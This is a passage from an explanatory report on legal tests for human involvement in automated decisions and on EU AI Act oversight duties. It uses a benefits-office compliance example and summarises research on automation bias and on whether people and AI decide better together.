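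The same reform made the test less important in one respect, because organisations in Britain may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards. They must give the person information about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records, so a disability claim is harder to automate than a housing claim. An organisation can lawfully decide the housing claim without a meaningful reviewer if it provides these safeguards.

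California's definition is more concrete. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decision-making technology cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, "review and analyze" it and any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

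The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026. Farella Braun + Martel's *California 2026 Employment Law Update* notes that Newsom cited their overlapping protections when he vetoed the 2025 employment bill. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing or jobs, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on notice, access and opting out. The agency had earlier proposed to also cover technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, but it dropped this. A lender with a properly involved reviewer therefore falls outside these duties, however much the software influences the reviewer.

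SB 947 does not replace California's privacy rules. An employer large enough to fall under the state's privacy statute may have to corroborate a dismissal under SB 947 and show real human involvement under the privacy rules.

### Labels on AI-written text

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied to deployers since August 2026, requires organisations to disclose their use of AI to generate or manipulate text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They do not have to disclose it if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation "holds editorial responsibility" for publishing it.

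Suppose the benefits office publishes an AI-written guide to new housing rules. The office must label the guide as AI-written unless an editor reviews it before publication and the office takes editorial responsibility. The exemption applies even if the editor changes nothing, on the theory that somebody has checked the text and will answer for its mistakes. The rule does not cover a letter refusing one person's claim, because the office does not publish it.

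The two conditions correspond roughly to authority and responsibility, and the second is much easier to meet. An office that publishes under its own name already has editorial responsibility in most cases, so the exemption usually depends on the review. The article sets no minimum for how thorough the review must be.

### Twenty seconds or twenty minutes

Two officers in the benefits office might both be trained and free to sign against the recommendation. One sees the recommendation and a short summary and spends 20 seconds on each claim, while the other opens the file, reads the letters and payslips, and spends 20 minutes. Several of the laws do not cover benefit claims, but their tests still show how much each law would require of an officer if it did.

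| Test | Does it cover a benefit claim? | 20 seconds | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Article 14: AI supports, the person decides | Yes, in Italy | Doubtful, because she hardly uses her power | Passes |
| Platform Work Directive: "taken by a human being" | No, platform workers only | Unclear, because a person did take the last step | Passes |
| SB 947: a human must "corroborate" | No, employees only | Unclear, because one matching record might be enough | Passes if she finds support for the output |
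| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | Yes, in the EU | Probably an automated decision | Probably a human decision, but open to dispute |
| UK: "meaningful human involvement" | Yes, in the UK | Probably not meaningful | Probably meaningful |
| California's privacy rules | No, businesses only | Fails unless the file is very short | Passes |
| AI Act, Article 50, for a published guide | No, published text only | Unclear | Probably exempt |

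The case of the officer with 20 seconds is clearest under California's privacy rules. She cannot review and analyse a tenancy agreement, three payslips and a letter in that time, so she fails the second condition, although she meets the other two. Rules that only reserve a decision to a person are less clear. If someone closed a courier's account after a 20-second look, a human would literally have made the decision. To find otherwise, a court would have to rely on the directive's purpose or its requirements on training and authority.

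The SCHUFA test creates a problem for the careful officer. Suppose the software recommends refusing 200 of the month's 1,000 claims. She reads all 200 files, agrees with 190 refusals and pays the other ten. She has then followed 95 per cent of the negative recommendations, which could fairly count as "almost all cases". A court that looked only at this rate would treat her like the colleague who reads nothing, even if she agreed so often because the software was accurate.

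Her best reply is that she based her decision on the file, not on the recommendation. In the SCHUFA case, the court had no comparable evidence that the bank had made a separate assessment. That case also involved a credit agency that calculated the score and a bank that used it, whereas the benefits office runs the software itself. The court's worry about a gap between two companies applies less directly here, because the office is responsible for the claimant's data at both stages. Even so, the officer who had 20 seconds seems to fall within Article 22 on either view, since only the recommendation could have determined her decision.

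The officer's authority matters as well as her time. If the careful officer can depart from a recommendation only after a manager unlocks the file, and the managers never do, she fails California's privacy test however long she reads. Her involvement would probably not be meaningful in Britain either. Italy's Article 14 would also be hard to satisfy, because she would lack the decision-making power that it requires the office to respect. But 20 seconds might be enough for a renewal that depends on one fact, such as whether the rent has changed, if the officer can see the official record.

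Suppose a benefits office in California uses software that ranks its officers by files completed per hour and recommends dismissing the slowest. A careful officer completes three an hour, while a colleague completes 180. From July 2027, SB 947 will protect the careful officer from dismissal based on that ranking alone, because the law covers public employers. But a reviewer could corroborate the ranking by counting her files, and the statute does not require the reviewer to consider whether her job was to read them properly.

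### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

When a rule applies only to decisions made without a human, an organisation can try to avoid it by adding a person to the process. If an office handles 1,000 claims a month, signing each one in 20 seconds takes about 5.6 hours. Spending 20 minutes on each takes about 333 hours, the full working time of 2.4 officers. If both counted as human decisions, the office would save about 328 hours a month by choosing the 20-second signature.

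It could also automate decisions openly where the law allows, and have a person review only those that claimants contest. If 50 claimants a month contested a decision and an officer spent 20 minutes on each, the reviews would take about 17 hours a month. Nominal review would take even less time. But if the law accepts it, it is the worst of the three options for claimants, because nobody reads their files carefully and they may lose the safeguards attached to automated decisions, including the right to demand a human review.

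Under European data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions, which the European Data Protection Board endorsed in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after automated fraud alerts. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not satisfied that their role had been much more than symbolic.

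The newer definitions reduce the incentive but create others. An employer that wants to avoid SB 947's notice can ask a manager for a one-line assessment and then claim that it relied primarily on the manager. Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings* warned, in advice on an early draft, that clicking "approve" would probably not be enough. That is still a sensible reading of "corroborate", but the final text could allow a reviewer to look at only one record. Publishers have a similar incentive under the AI Act to skim a text instead of adding a label that readers would notice.

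A challenge then depends on proof of what the officer did, and the person affected usually has very little. A claimant receives the same signed letter whether the officer spent 20 seconds on the file or 20 minutes. SB 947 deals with this best because it requires the employer to prove what its reviewer did. Elsewhere, a claimant may need the office's access logs. Logs showing 180 signed decisions in an hour are better evidence of the officer's role than a signature, but the office must have kept them and the claimant must be able to obtain them.

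## The duty of effective human oversight in the EU AI Act

Under the laws on reserved decisions, a court looks back at one case to determine whether a person really decided it. The EU AI Act adds a duty that begins earlier, when a company designs a high-risk system and an organisation prepares to use it. Article 14 requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee effectively, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign that oversight to people who are able to do it. Neither article requires a person to approve every output. The Act would allow a benefits office to let software renew simple claims overnight, for example, provided the oversight matched the risk.

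### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product or safety component that already falls under the EU product-safety laws in Annex I, such as AI in a medical device. It can also have a use listed in Annex III, which National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* summarises as sensitive areas such as biometrics, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and justice. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, includes certain uses that control access to essential public services. It also notes that when nobody can find out how a system reached a decision, such as one on an application for a public benefit scheme, it is hard to check whether the decision was fair. The benefits software is therefore almost certainly high-risk.

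Having an officer review the software's output does not change whether the system is high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), released for comment in May 2026, as saying that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". The law firm Arthur Cox explains that this is because a reviewer changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which it is used. A nominal reviewer might take a decision outside a rule on "solely" automated decisions, but would not take the software outside the high-risk rules.

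A provider can also avoid the oversight duty under Article 6(3) by deciding for itself that its Annex III system poses no significant risk. No authority checks this decision before the system goes on sale. One ground for the exemption is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Software that recommends "refuse" before the officer has read the file is unlikely to qualify. But if the officer decides first and the software then flags decisions that depart from the office's usual pattern, the provider might claim the exemption, even though officers might still change their minds whenever a flag appeared. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, by the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, calls this a protection gap, because the duty to counter automation bias applies only to systems classified as high-risk.

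Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The benefits office therefore has until December 2027 to prepare. The Omnibus did not change the core duties or the wording of Article 26. It also clarified a grace period for systems already on the market, so an office that bought its software earlier would have to check when the duties apply to it.

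### What the provider has to build

The aim of oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight therefore supplements good data and accurate software and cannot replace them. The aim covers normal use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A provider that sells to busy offices can foresee that some officers will approve recommendations in bulk, so it arguably must design for that too.

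Oversight measures must be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Software that stops payments by itself needs more oversight than software that only drafts a letter for an officer to send. More oversight is also needed when an error could leave a family without rent money than when it would delay a bus pass. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a screen that shows the payslips beside the recommendation, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of every refusal, or do both.

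The European Commission's text then lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies. An officer would need to know that the software handles self-employed people badly, and to notice if refusals doubled in a week.
- They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations for people to decide on.
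- They must be able to interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows "refuse, 0.7", the officer has to know whether 0.7 is the probability that the claim is invalid or a score on some other scale.
- They must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. An officer disregards a recommendation by deciding from the file alone, overrides it by entering a different result, and reverses it by undoing a refusal that has already taken effect.
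- They must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider's duty is to make these five abilities possible. A provider could meet that duty and still sell the system to an office that gives its staff 20 seconds to review each file. The Act deals with how the office uses the system in Article 26.

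### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by features such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if stadium cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, a guard may not turn the visitor away based on the guard's check alone.

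The word "separately" matters a good deal. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in 100. If the second reviewer follows the first, the rate stays at one in ten and the stadium gains nothing from the second review.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty. When police run recorded footage through a biometric identification system, Article 26 still prohibits them from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output.

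### What the deployer owes, and to whom

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Each requirement addresses a different problem. A new recruit may lack competence in benefits law, while an experienced officer may lack training on the software. An officer who needs a manager to unlock the file lacks authority. An officer who has all three but must read 1,000 files alone lacks support, at least on a natural reading of the word.

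The provider must give the deployer a system that people can oversee and instructions for using it. The deployer must follow those instructions and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which regulates products on sale. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider first, then the distributor and the authority. It must also tell claimants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, and an employer must tell its workers and their representatives before using such a system on them. The deployer's duties fall on the office rather than the individual officer.

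Public bodies have extra duties. The benefits office may not use a system that should have been registered in the EU's database of high-risk systems but was not. Before first using a system, it must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The consolidated law in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* requires this assessment to describe how the office will carry out human oversight.

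An office can also become a provider without writing any software if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses a general-purpose chatbot to judge benefit claims. It must then meet all the requirements of Article 14. The original company is no longer the provider of that system, but it must share information on known limitations and failure modes unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

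### Guidelines and a draft standard

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 help a company work out whether its system is high-risk, but do not explain how to oversee it. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists further guidelines that the Commission planned to develop in 2026, including separate ones on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers. National authorities have provided some of the missing guidance. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers practical recommendations for use until European standards are ready.

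Those standards have legal effect even though providers need not follow them. According to the EU's Joint Research Centre, systems built to a harmonised standard have a presumption of conformity once the EU has published the standard in its Official Journal. Work on the standards has been so slow that CEN and CENELEC (2025), two of the European standards bodies, adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure to speed it up.

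DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft standard on human oversight, appeared on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. The draft distinguishes retrospective review, interventions triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has clauses on how quickly an overseer must react, what follows when human intervention in real time is technically infeasible, and what to do about overload. Separate clauses cover disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and another covers the independence of the people who review biometric matches. Because the standard is still a draft, following it does not yet create a presumption of conformity.

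### The trouble with a duty of awareness

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name one. Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticisms are that the clause is hard to enforce and that it places the duty on a party that controls only some of the bias's causes.

Courts can establish whether someone was aware of something, as they establish intent in criminal trials, but the provider only has to "enable" awareness that people tend to over-rely on software. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that adding a pop-up warning about this tendency is not enough by itself, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so somebody has to find out whether the warning worked. On their view, evidence that officers did over-rely on the software could count against the provider, which would face a substantial fine.

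That evidence is also hard to get. One wrong signature proves little, because careful officers also make mistakes. Psychologists usually detect the bias through experiments involving many decisions, and re-enacting an office's work for a court would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who would examine the working conditions and look for signs such as time stamps too close together.

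The court would also have to know what an unbiased officer would have decided before it could call an officer biased. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from recruitment in which a provider treats its software as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the software invites three women and four men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The person overseeing the software might reasonably accept the result, and EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's threshold. It would be hard to show whether she had used her own judgment or deferred to the software.

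This objection is strongest in a lawsuit about one decision. A market surveillance authority inspecting the benefits office could examine a year of logs, and would find plenty of evidence in 12,000 decisions. Many benefit claims also have a right answer. For example, a claimant's rent is either above the limit or below it.

Research has linked automation bias to tiredness, workload, training, accountability for the outcome, task difficulty, the social environment and screen design. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the rest. Yet Article 14's clause on awareness of automation bias is addressed to providers. Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading Article 26 together with Article 14, so that the "necessary" training and support include whatever is needed to counter the bias. This interpretation is plausible, but a deployer could dispute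 it because Article 26 never mentions automation bias.

They also warn about the opposite error. A provider worried about fines might design software that encourages officers to reject good recommendations, which would harm claimants whom officers refused after the software had correctly marked them for payment.

They propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies. They consider testing each oversight arrangement a possible gold standard but doubt that legislators or standards bodies would want to require anything so costly. The 2026 draft standard does include clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. If the testing clause stays in the final standard and providers apply it seriously, it will answer part of the first complaint, but standards for providers do little about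 the second.

### Conditions that somebody can check

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 20 researchers from fields including computer science, psychology and law, defines human oversight as a deliberate activity intended to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

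This definition judges oversight by its results and the overseer's working conditions rather than by her state of mind. Gaube and colleagues name three conditions for monitoring: the right information must be available to the overseer, she must be able to notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. The first condition fails if a claimant's letter is missing from the system. The second fails if the letter is there but behind a tab that nobody opens. The third fails if the officer reads the letter but does not know that the software marks down any file with a letter.

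The other two conditions are that the overseer must be able to intervene and that intervening must be feasible. The first requires authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation. The second depends on the time, effort, cost and risk involved. For example, an officer with full authority to stop the software may never do so because 1,000 families would go unpaid.

An inspector can check most of these conditions without guessing at anyone's state of mind, and can identify who is able to fix each one. The provider is best placed to make information available and noticeable, while the deployer controls how much authority and time the overseer has. Both affect how the overseer interprets the information, the provider through the instructions and the deployer through training.

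Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. An officer corrects individual claims in real time. At the systemic level, an analyst reviews weeks of results and has the software retrained or the work reorganised. A compliance officer enforces legal and contractual obligations. The layers matter because an officer who sees five files affected by the hidden rule about letters in a day might correct them all without suspecting a pattern, whereas an analyst comparing refusal rates over three months could find it.

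The evidence for the framework is still thin. The team tried out a template based on it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling in the template revealed that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other, a problem that could also arise in the two-person biometric check. The trials did not measure whether using the template reduces harm. The framework also does not settle what a fair decision is when the provider and deployer disagree. The team acknowledges that people are bad at watching passively for long periods, and that productivity targets can reward officers for accepting outputs quickly.

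### A compliance case for the benefits office

Suppose the office wants to show in December 2027 that its oversight works. It receives 1,000 claims a month, and the software recommends refusing 200 of them. The figures here are invented, but an office could get real ones from a short pilot.

The office first calculates how much time the checks will take. In the pilot, officers needed 20 minutes to check a recommended refusal properly and ten minutes for a recommended payment. At that rate, refusals take 67 hours a month and payments 133, for a total of 200. Test files, second readings and training add about 37 hours. Two officers working 140 hours each have 280, which leaves a margin of 43 hours. The margin disappears if claims rise by 30 per cent or one officer falls ill, so the office trains a third person as cover. It also decides in advance to handle any backlog through longer waits or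 borrowed staff, without reducing the time spent on each file.

The deployer then records who the overseers are, what training they have had and what they may do without asking a manager. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, organisations tend to assume that an organisational chart is enough. A chart can confirm an officer's post but not her ability to interpret a confidence score.

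Each time an officer departs from a recommendation, she records the reason in one sentence, and a colleague rereads the file. In one month the officers override 48 recommendations, and the second readers agree with 38 of the overrides. The ten disputed cases may reflect overcorrection, an error that a campaign against automation bias would miss. The office does not rank its officers by speed. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) argues that the Act calls for somebody who can override the system, while the systems penalise that person. An officer who loses a bonus for every override has the formal authority to override but a financial reason not to use it.

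Override records don't include the errors that everybody missed, so each month the office plants 40 test files with recommendations it knows to be wrong, half of them refusals and half payments. The claimants are fictitious, and the payment system blocks the files so no money is paid out. Officers know that some files are tests but not which ones. Suppose they catch 30 of the 40, or 75 per cent. If the software makes the wrong recommendation on 50 real claims a month and officers catch the same share, 12 or 13 wrong decisions still go out.

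With only 40 test files, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 60 and 86 per cent, which would mean between seven and 20 wrong decisions. A year of tests would narrow the range. The result is also too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, so the office models them on mistakes that claimants have successfully appealed.

The last part of the case is a safe way to stop the software. For a benefits office, a safe state is one in which existing payments continue, no claim is refused by default, and unfinished files return to the officers without a recommendation. Any officer can pause the software for one type of claim, but only the head of the office can restart it. Without the software, each claim takes 40 minutes, so two officers can decide only 420 of the 1,000 claims each month. To make stopping practical, the office arranges to borrow staff, gives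 priority to claimants at risk of eviction, and rehearses the switch to manual work twice a year.

| Part of the case | What the Act demands | Good practice |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Competent, trained overseers with authority and support | Two officers, a trained substitute and a written record of their powers |
| Time per file | No set number of minutes, though "support" arguably includes enough time | 20 minutes for refusals and ten for payments |
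| Override records | The provider must make overriding possible, and the office must keep automatic logs under its control for at least six months | A written reason and a second reading for each override |
| Seeded errors | No explicit duty | 40 test files a month |
| Safe stop | The provider must supply a stop procedure, and the office must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk | Borrowed staff, an order of priority and rehearsals |
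| Written plan | A description of the oversight in the fundamental rights assessment | The figures above, updated from each month's results |

The Act requires the office to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If claimants have a year to appeal, the office should keep the logs for at least that long. Seeded errors would be almost compulsory if courts accepted Laux and Ruschemeier's view that somebody must check whether measures against automation bias work.

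The provider's instructions can also change what the law requires of the office. Article 26 leaves the office free to organise its own staff, but it must carry out the oversight measures that the provider has identified. If the instructions call for 20 minutes on each refusal and a monthly test, the office is legally required to do both. A provider competing on price has a reason to leave such numbers out, because every hour of oversight it prescribes makes its software more expensive to use.

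## Whether people and AI systems decide better together

A benefits office can give its overseers the training, authority and time that the AI Act requires and still decide fewer claims correctly than its software would alone. Assessing how well officers and software decide together requires two comparisons. The first tests for human augmentation, where officers decide better with the software than without it. The second tests for human-AI synergy, where officers and software together decide better than either would alone.

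Suppose officers get 75 per cent of claims right alone, the software gets 90 per cent right alone, and officers using the software get 85 per cent right. A supplier could truthfully advertise that the software improves officers' accuracy by ten percentage points, and a critic could truthfully object that it would be more accurate without them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone point out in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) that augmentation, meaning improvement over people working alone, can be the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. An office that is free to automate fully also needs to know how the software performs alone.

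### The arithmetic of review

Three numbers determine whether a review makes yes-or-no decisions more accurate. Let *a* be the share of cases the system gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly reverses. The right decisions after the review are the system's right answers that survive, *a*(1 − *w*), plus the errors that the reviewer corrects, (1 − *a*)*c*:

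joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The review helps if this is greater than *a*. Subtracting *a* from both gives (1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*, which means that corrections must outnumber wrong reversals. Rearranged as a ratio, the condition is:

*c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

To improve on a system that is right 80 per cent of the time, a reviewer has to be more than 4 times as likely to reverse a given error as a given right answer. The threshold rises to 9 times for a system that is right 90 per cent of the time and 99 times for one that is right 99 per cent of the time.

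Suppose an office handles 1,000 claims, and its officers correct 40 per cent of the software's errors and wrongly reverse 5 per cent of its right answers, a ratio of 8. If the software is 80 per cent accurate, the officers correct 80 of its 200 errors and wrongly reverse 40 of its 800 right answers, which raises accuracy to 84 per cent. If a new version is 90 per cent accurate and the officers work exactly as before, they correct 40 of its 100 errors but wrongly reverse 45 of its 900 right answers, which lowers accuracy to 89.5 per cent. These officers improve accuracy only when the software is less than about 89 per cent accurate.

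More careful officers can improve on much better software. In the compliance case for the AI Act, the software was wrong on 50 of 1,000 claims, and second readers agreed with 38 of the officers' 48 overrides. If the second readers were right, the officers corrected 76 per cent of the software's errors and spoiled about 1 per cent of its right answers. The first rate is about 72 times the second, far above the 19 times needed to improve accuracy, which rises from 95 to 97.8 per cent.

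### When one error does more harm than another

Accuracy gives wrongful refusals and wrongful payments equal weight, but a family that wrongly loses its rent money would consider the refusal worse, and a legislature might agree. In both offices in the table, officers again correct 40 per cent of all errors and change 5 per cent of all right answers to wrong ones. The last column counts each wrongful refusal as five times as harmful as a wrongful payment.

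| 1,000 claims | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | All errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software at 90 per cent, no review | 60 | 40 | 100 | 340 |
| The same software, lenient officers | 41 | 64 | 105 | 269 |
| Software at 80 per cent, no review | 100 | 100 | 200 | 600 |
| The same software, suspicious officers | 125 | 35 | 160 | 660 |

The lenient officers reverse 24 wrongful refusals and stop 16 wrongful payments. Most of their own mistakes are payments to people whom the software had rightly refused, so they reduce the harm the office does even though they make it less accurate. The suspicious officers make the office more accurate by stopping 70 wrongful payments, but they increase the harm because they reverse only ten wrongful refusals and refuse 35 claimants whom the software would rightly have paid.

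Whether human review is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrongful refusal is compared with a wrongful payment. Lenient review is worth having if a wrongful refusal is at least 1.3 times as harmful, and suspicious review does more harm than good if it is more than 2.6 times as harmful. Experiments on accuracy cannot determine this ratio, because it is a judgment about how much each error matters.

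*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, reports that AI assistance helps doctors find more adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, but also raises the removal of hyperplastic polyps by 39 per cent. Removing these polyps can add laboratory costs and worry the patient without preventing cancer. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that the technology reduces cancer cases or deaths, so nobody can say precisely how many needless removals the extra detection justifies.

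### The average result of hundreds of experiments

In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. That loss was small but unlikely to be due to chance, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.39.

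The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI system performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI system alone when the system was better (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment, people alone judged whether hotel reviews were fake with 55 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for the AI system and 69 per cent for the two together. In the same experiment, people alone classified pictures of birds with 81 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for the AI system and 90 per cent for the two together.

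The formula above implies that the people judging hotel reviews must have spoiled more than 5 per cent of the system's right answers, even if they caught none of its errors. The bird-watchers must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the system. This is a hypothesis, but it is consistent with the formula, since such people would correct more of the system's errors (a high *c*) and spoil fewer of its right answers (a low *w*).

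The average loss seemed to be shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI systems, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022 and 2023. A reader could have hoped that newer, generative AI would bring synergy.

Its successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), does not support this. It used AI agents to find, screen and analyse experiments with generative AI, and had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers by 26 October, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI system alone, and in these, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced this loss to 0.20.

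These figures have several weaknesses. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits from AI, which may mean that 0.53 is too high. The agents could have misread papers, and the team checked only 30 papers at each stage. Using the higher of two noisy scores as the baseline also tends to set the baseline too high, which makes synergy look rarer than it is. Results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular office. Still, two analyses of almost entirely different sets of studies found results in the same direction, and a regulator should not assume that adding a person to a good system makes it more accurate.

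### Overseers and a discriminatory system

EU legislators want human oversight to protect people from discrimination as well as from inaccurate decisions. Researchers led from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether it does, with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They first had 528 members of the public add up as many sums as they could in five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train AI models to predict who would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly, while the "fair" models used neither.

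Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, as an employer or a lender, and earned more for picking applicants who had performed well. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one. The researchers told those with a model whether relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women, but their nationality bias remained. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. Despite the warning, they were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, which is a problem for a law that relies on making overseers aware of a risk.

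The professionals did not follow either model closely. When a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias. But the generic model still shifted their choices in its direction. Overseers who reject much of a model's advice can still accept the discriminatory part, because nothing ensures that they reject the unfair advice.

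Oversight had little chance to succeed in the experiment because the professionals saw only the same facts about each applicant as the generic model did and never learned how their choices turned out. In interviews afterwards, 13 volunteers asked for feedback on outcomes and guidance on when to override. They also put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, which suggests that an employer's instructions may matter more than its overseers' own opinions.

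### Doctors and wrong advice

Randomised trials in medicine show both a lack of synergy between doctors and AI and a tendency for doctors to follow bad advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, let some doctors use GPT-4 on written cases while others used only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 doctors, those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

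Researchers measure automation bias by deliberately giving people wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 per cent to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

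Those last figures are estimates of *c*, the share of errors that a reviewer corrects. In the 40 later cases, the suggestions were right 70 per cent of the time. At that rate, the very experienced readers would be right more often than the suggestions if they changed fewer than about 20 per cent of the right ones to wrong answers. For the inexperienced readers, the limit would be only 8 per cent. Experience therefore helps, but even the very experienced readers failed to correct most of the wrong suggestions.

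Training people to use AI does not remove the effect either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73 per cent, while those who were offered recommendations without planted errors scored 85 per cent. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment.

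That gap probably overstates automation bias, because the trial had no group without AI. Doctors given flawed recommendations on three cases both received bad advice and missed out on good advice, and either could lower their scores. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI. Correct AI advice made correct decisions far more likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below what people achieved alone, so bad advice can do harm beyond the loss of good advice.

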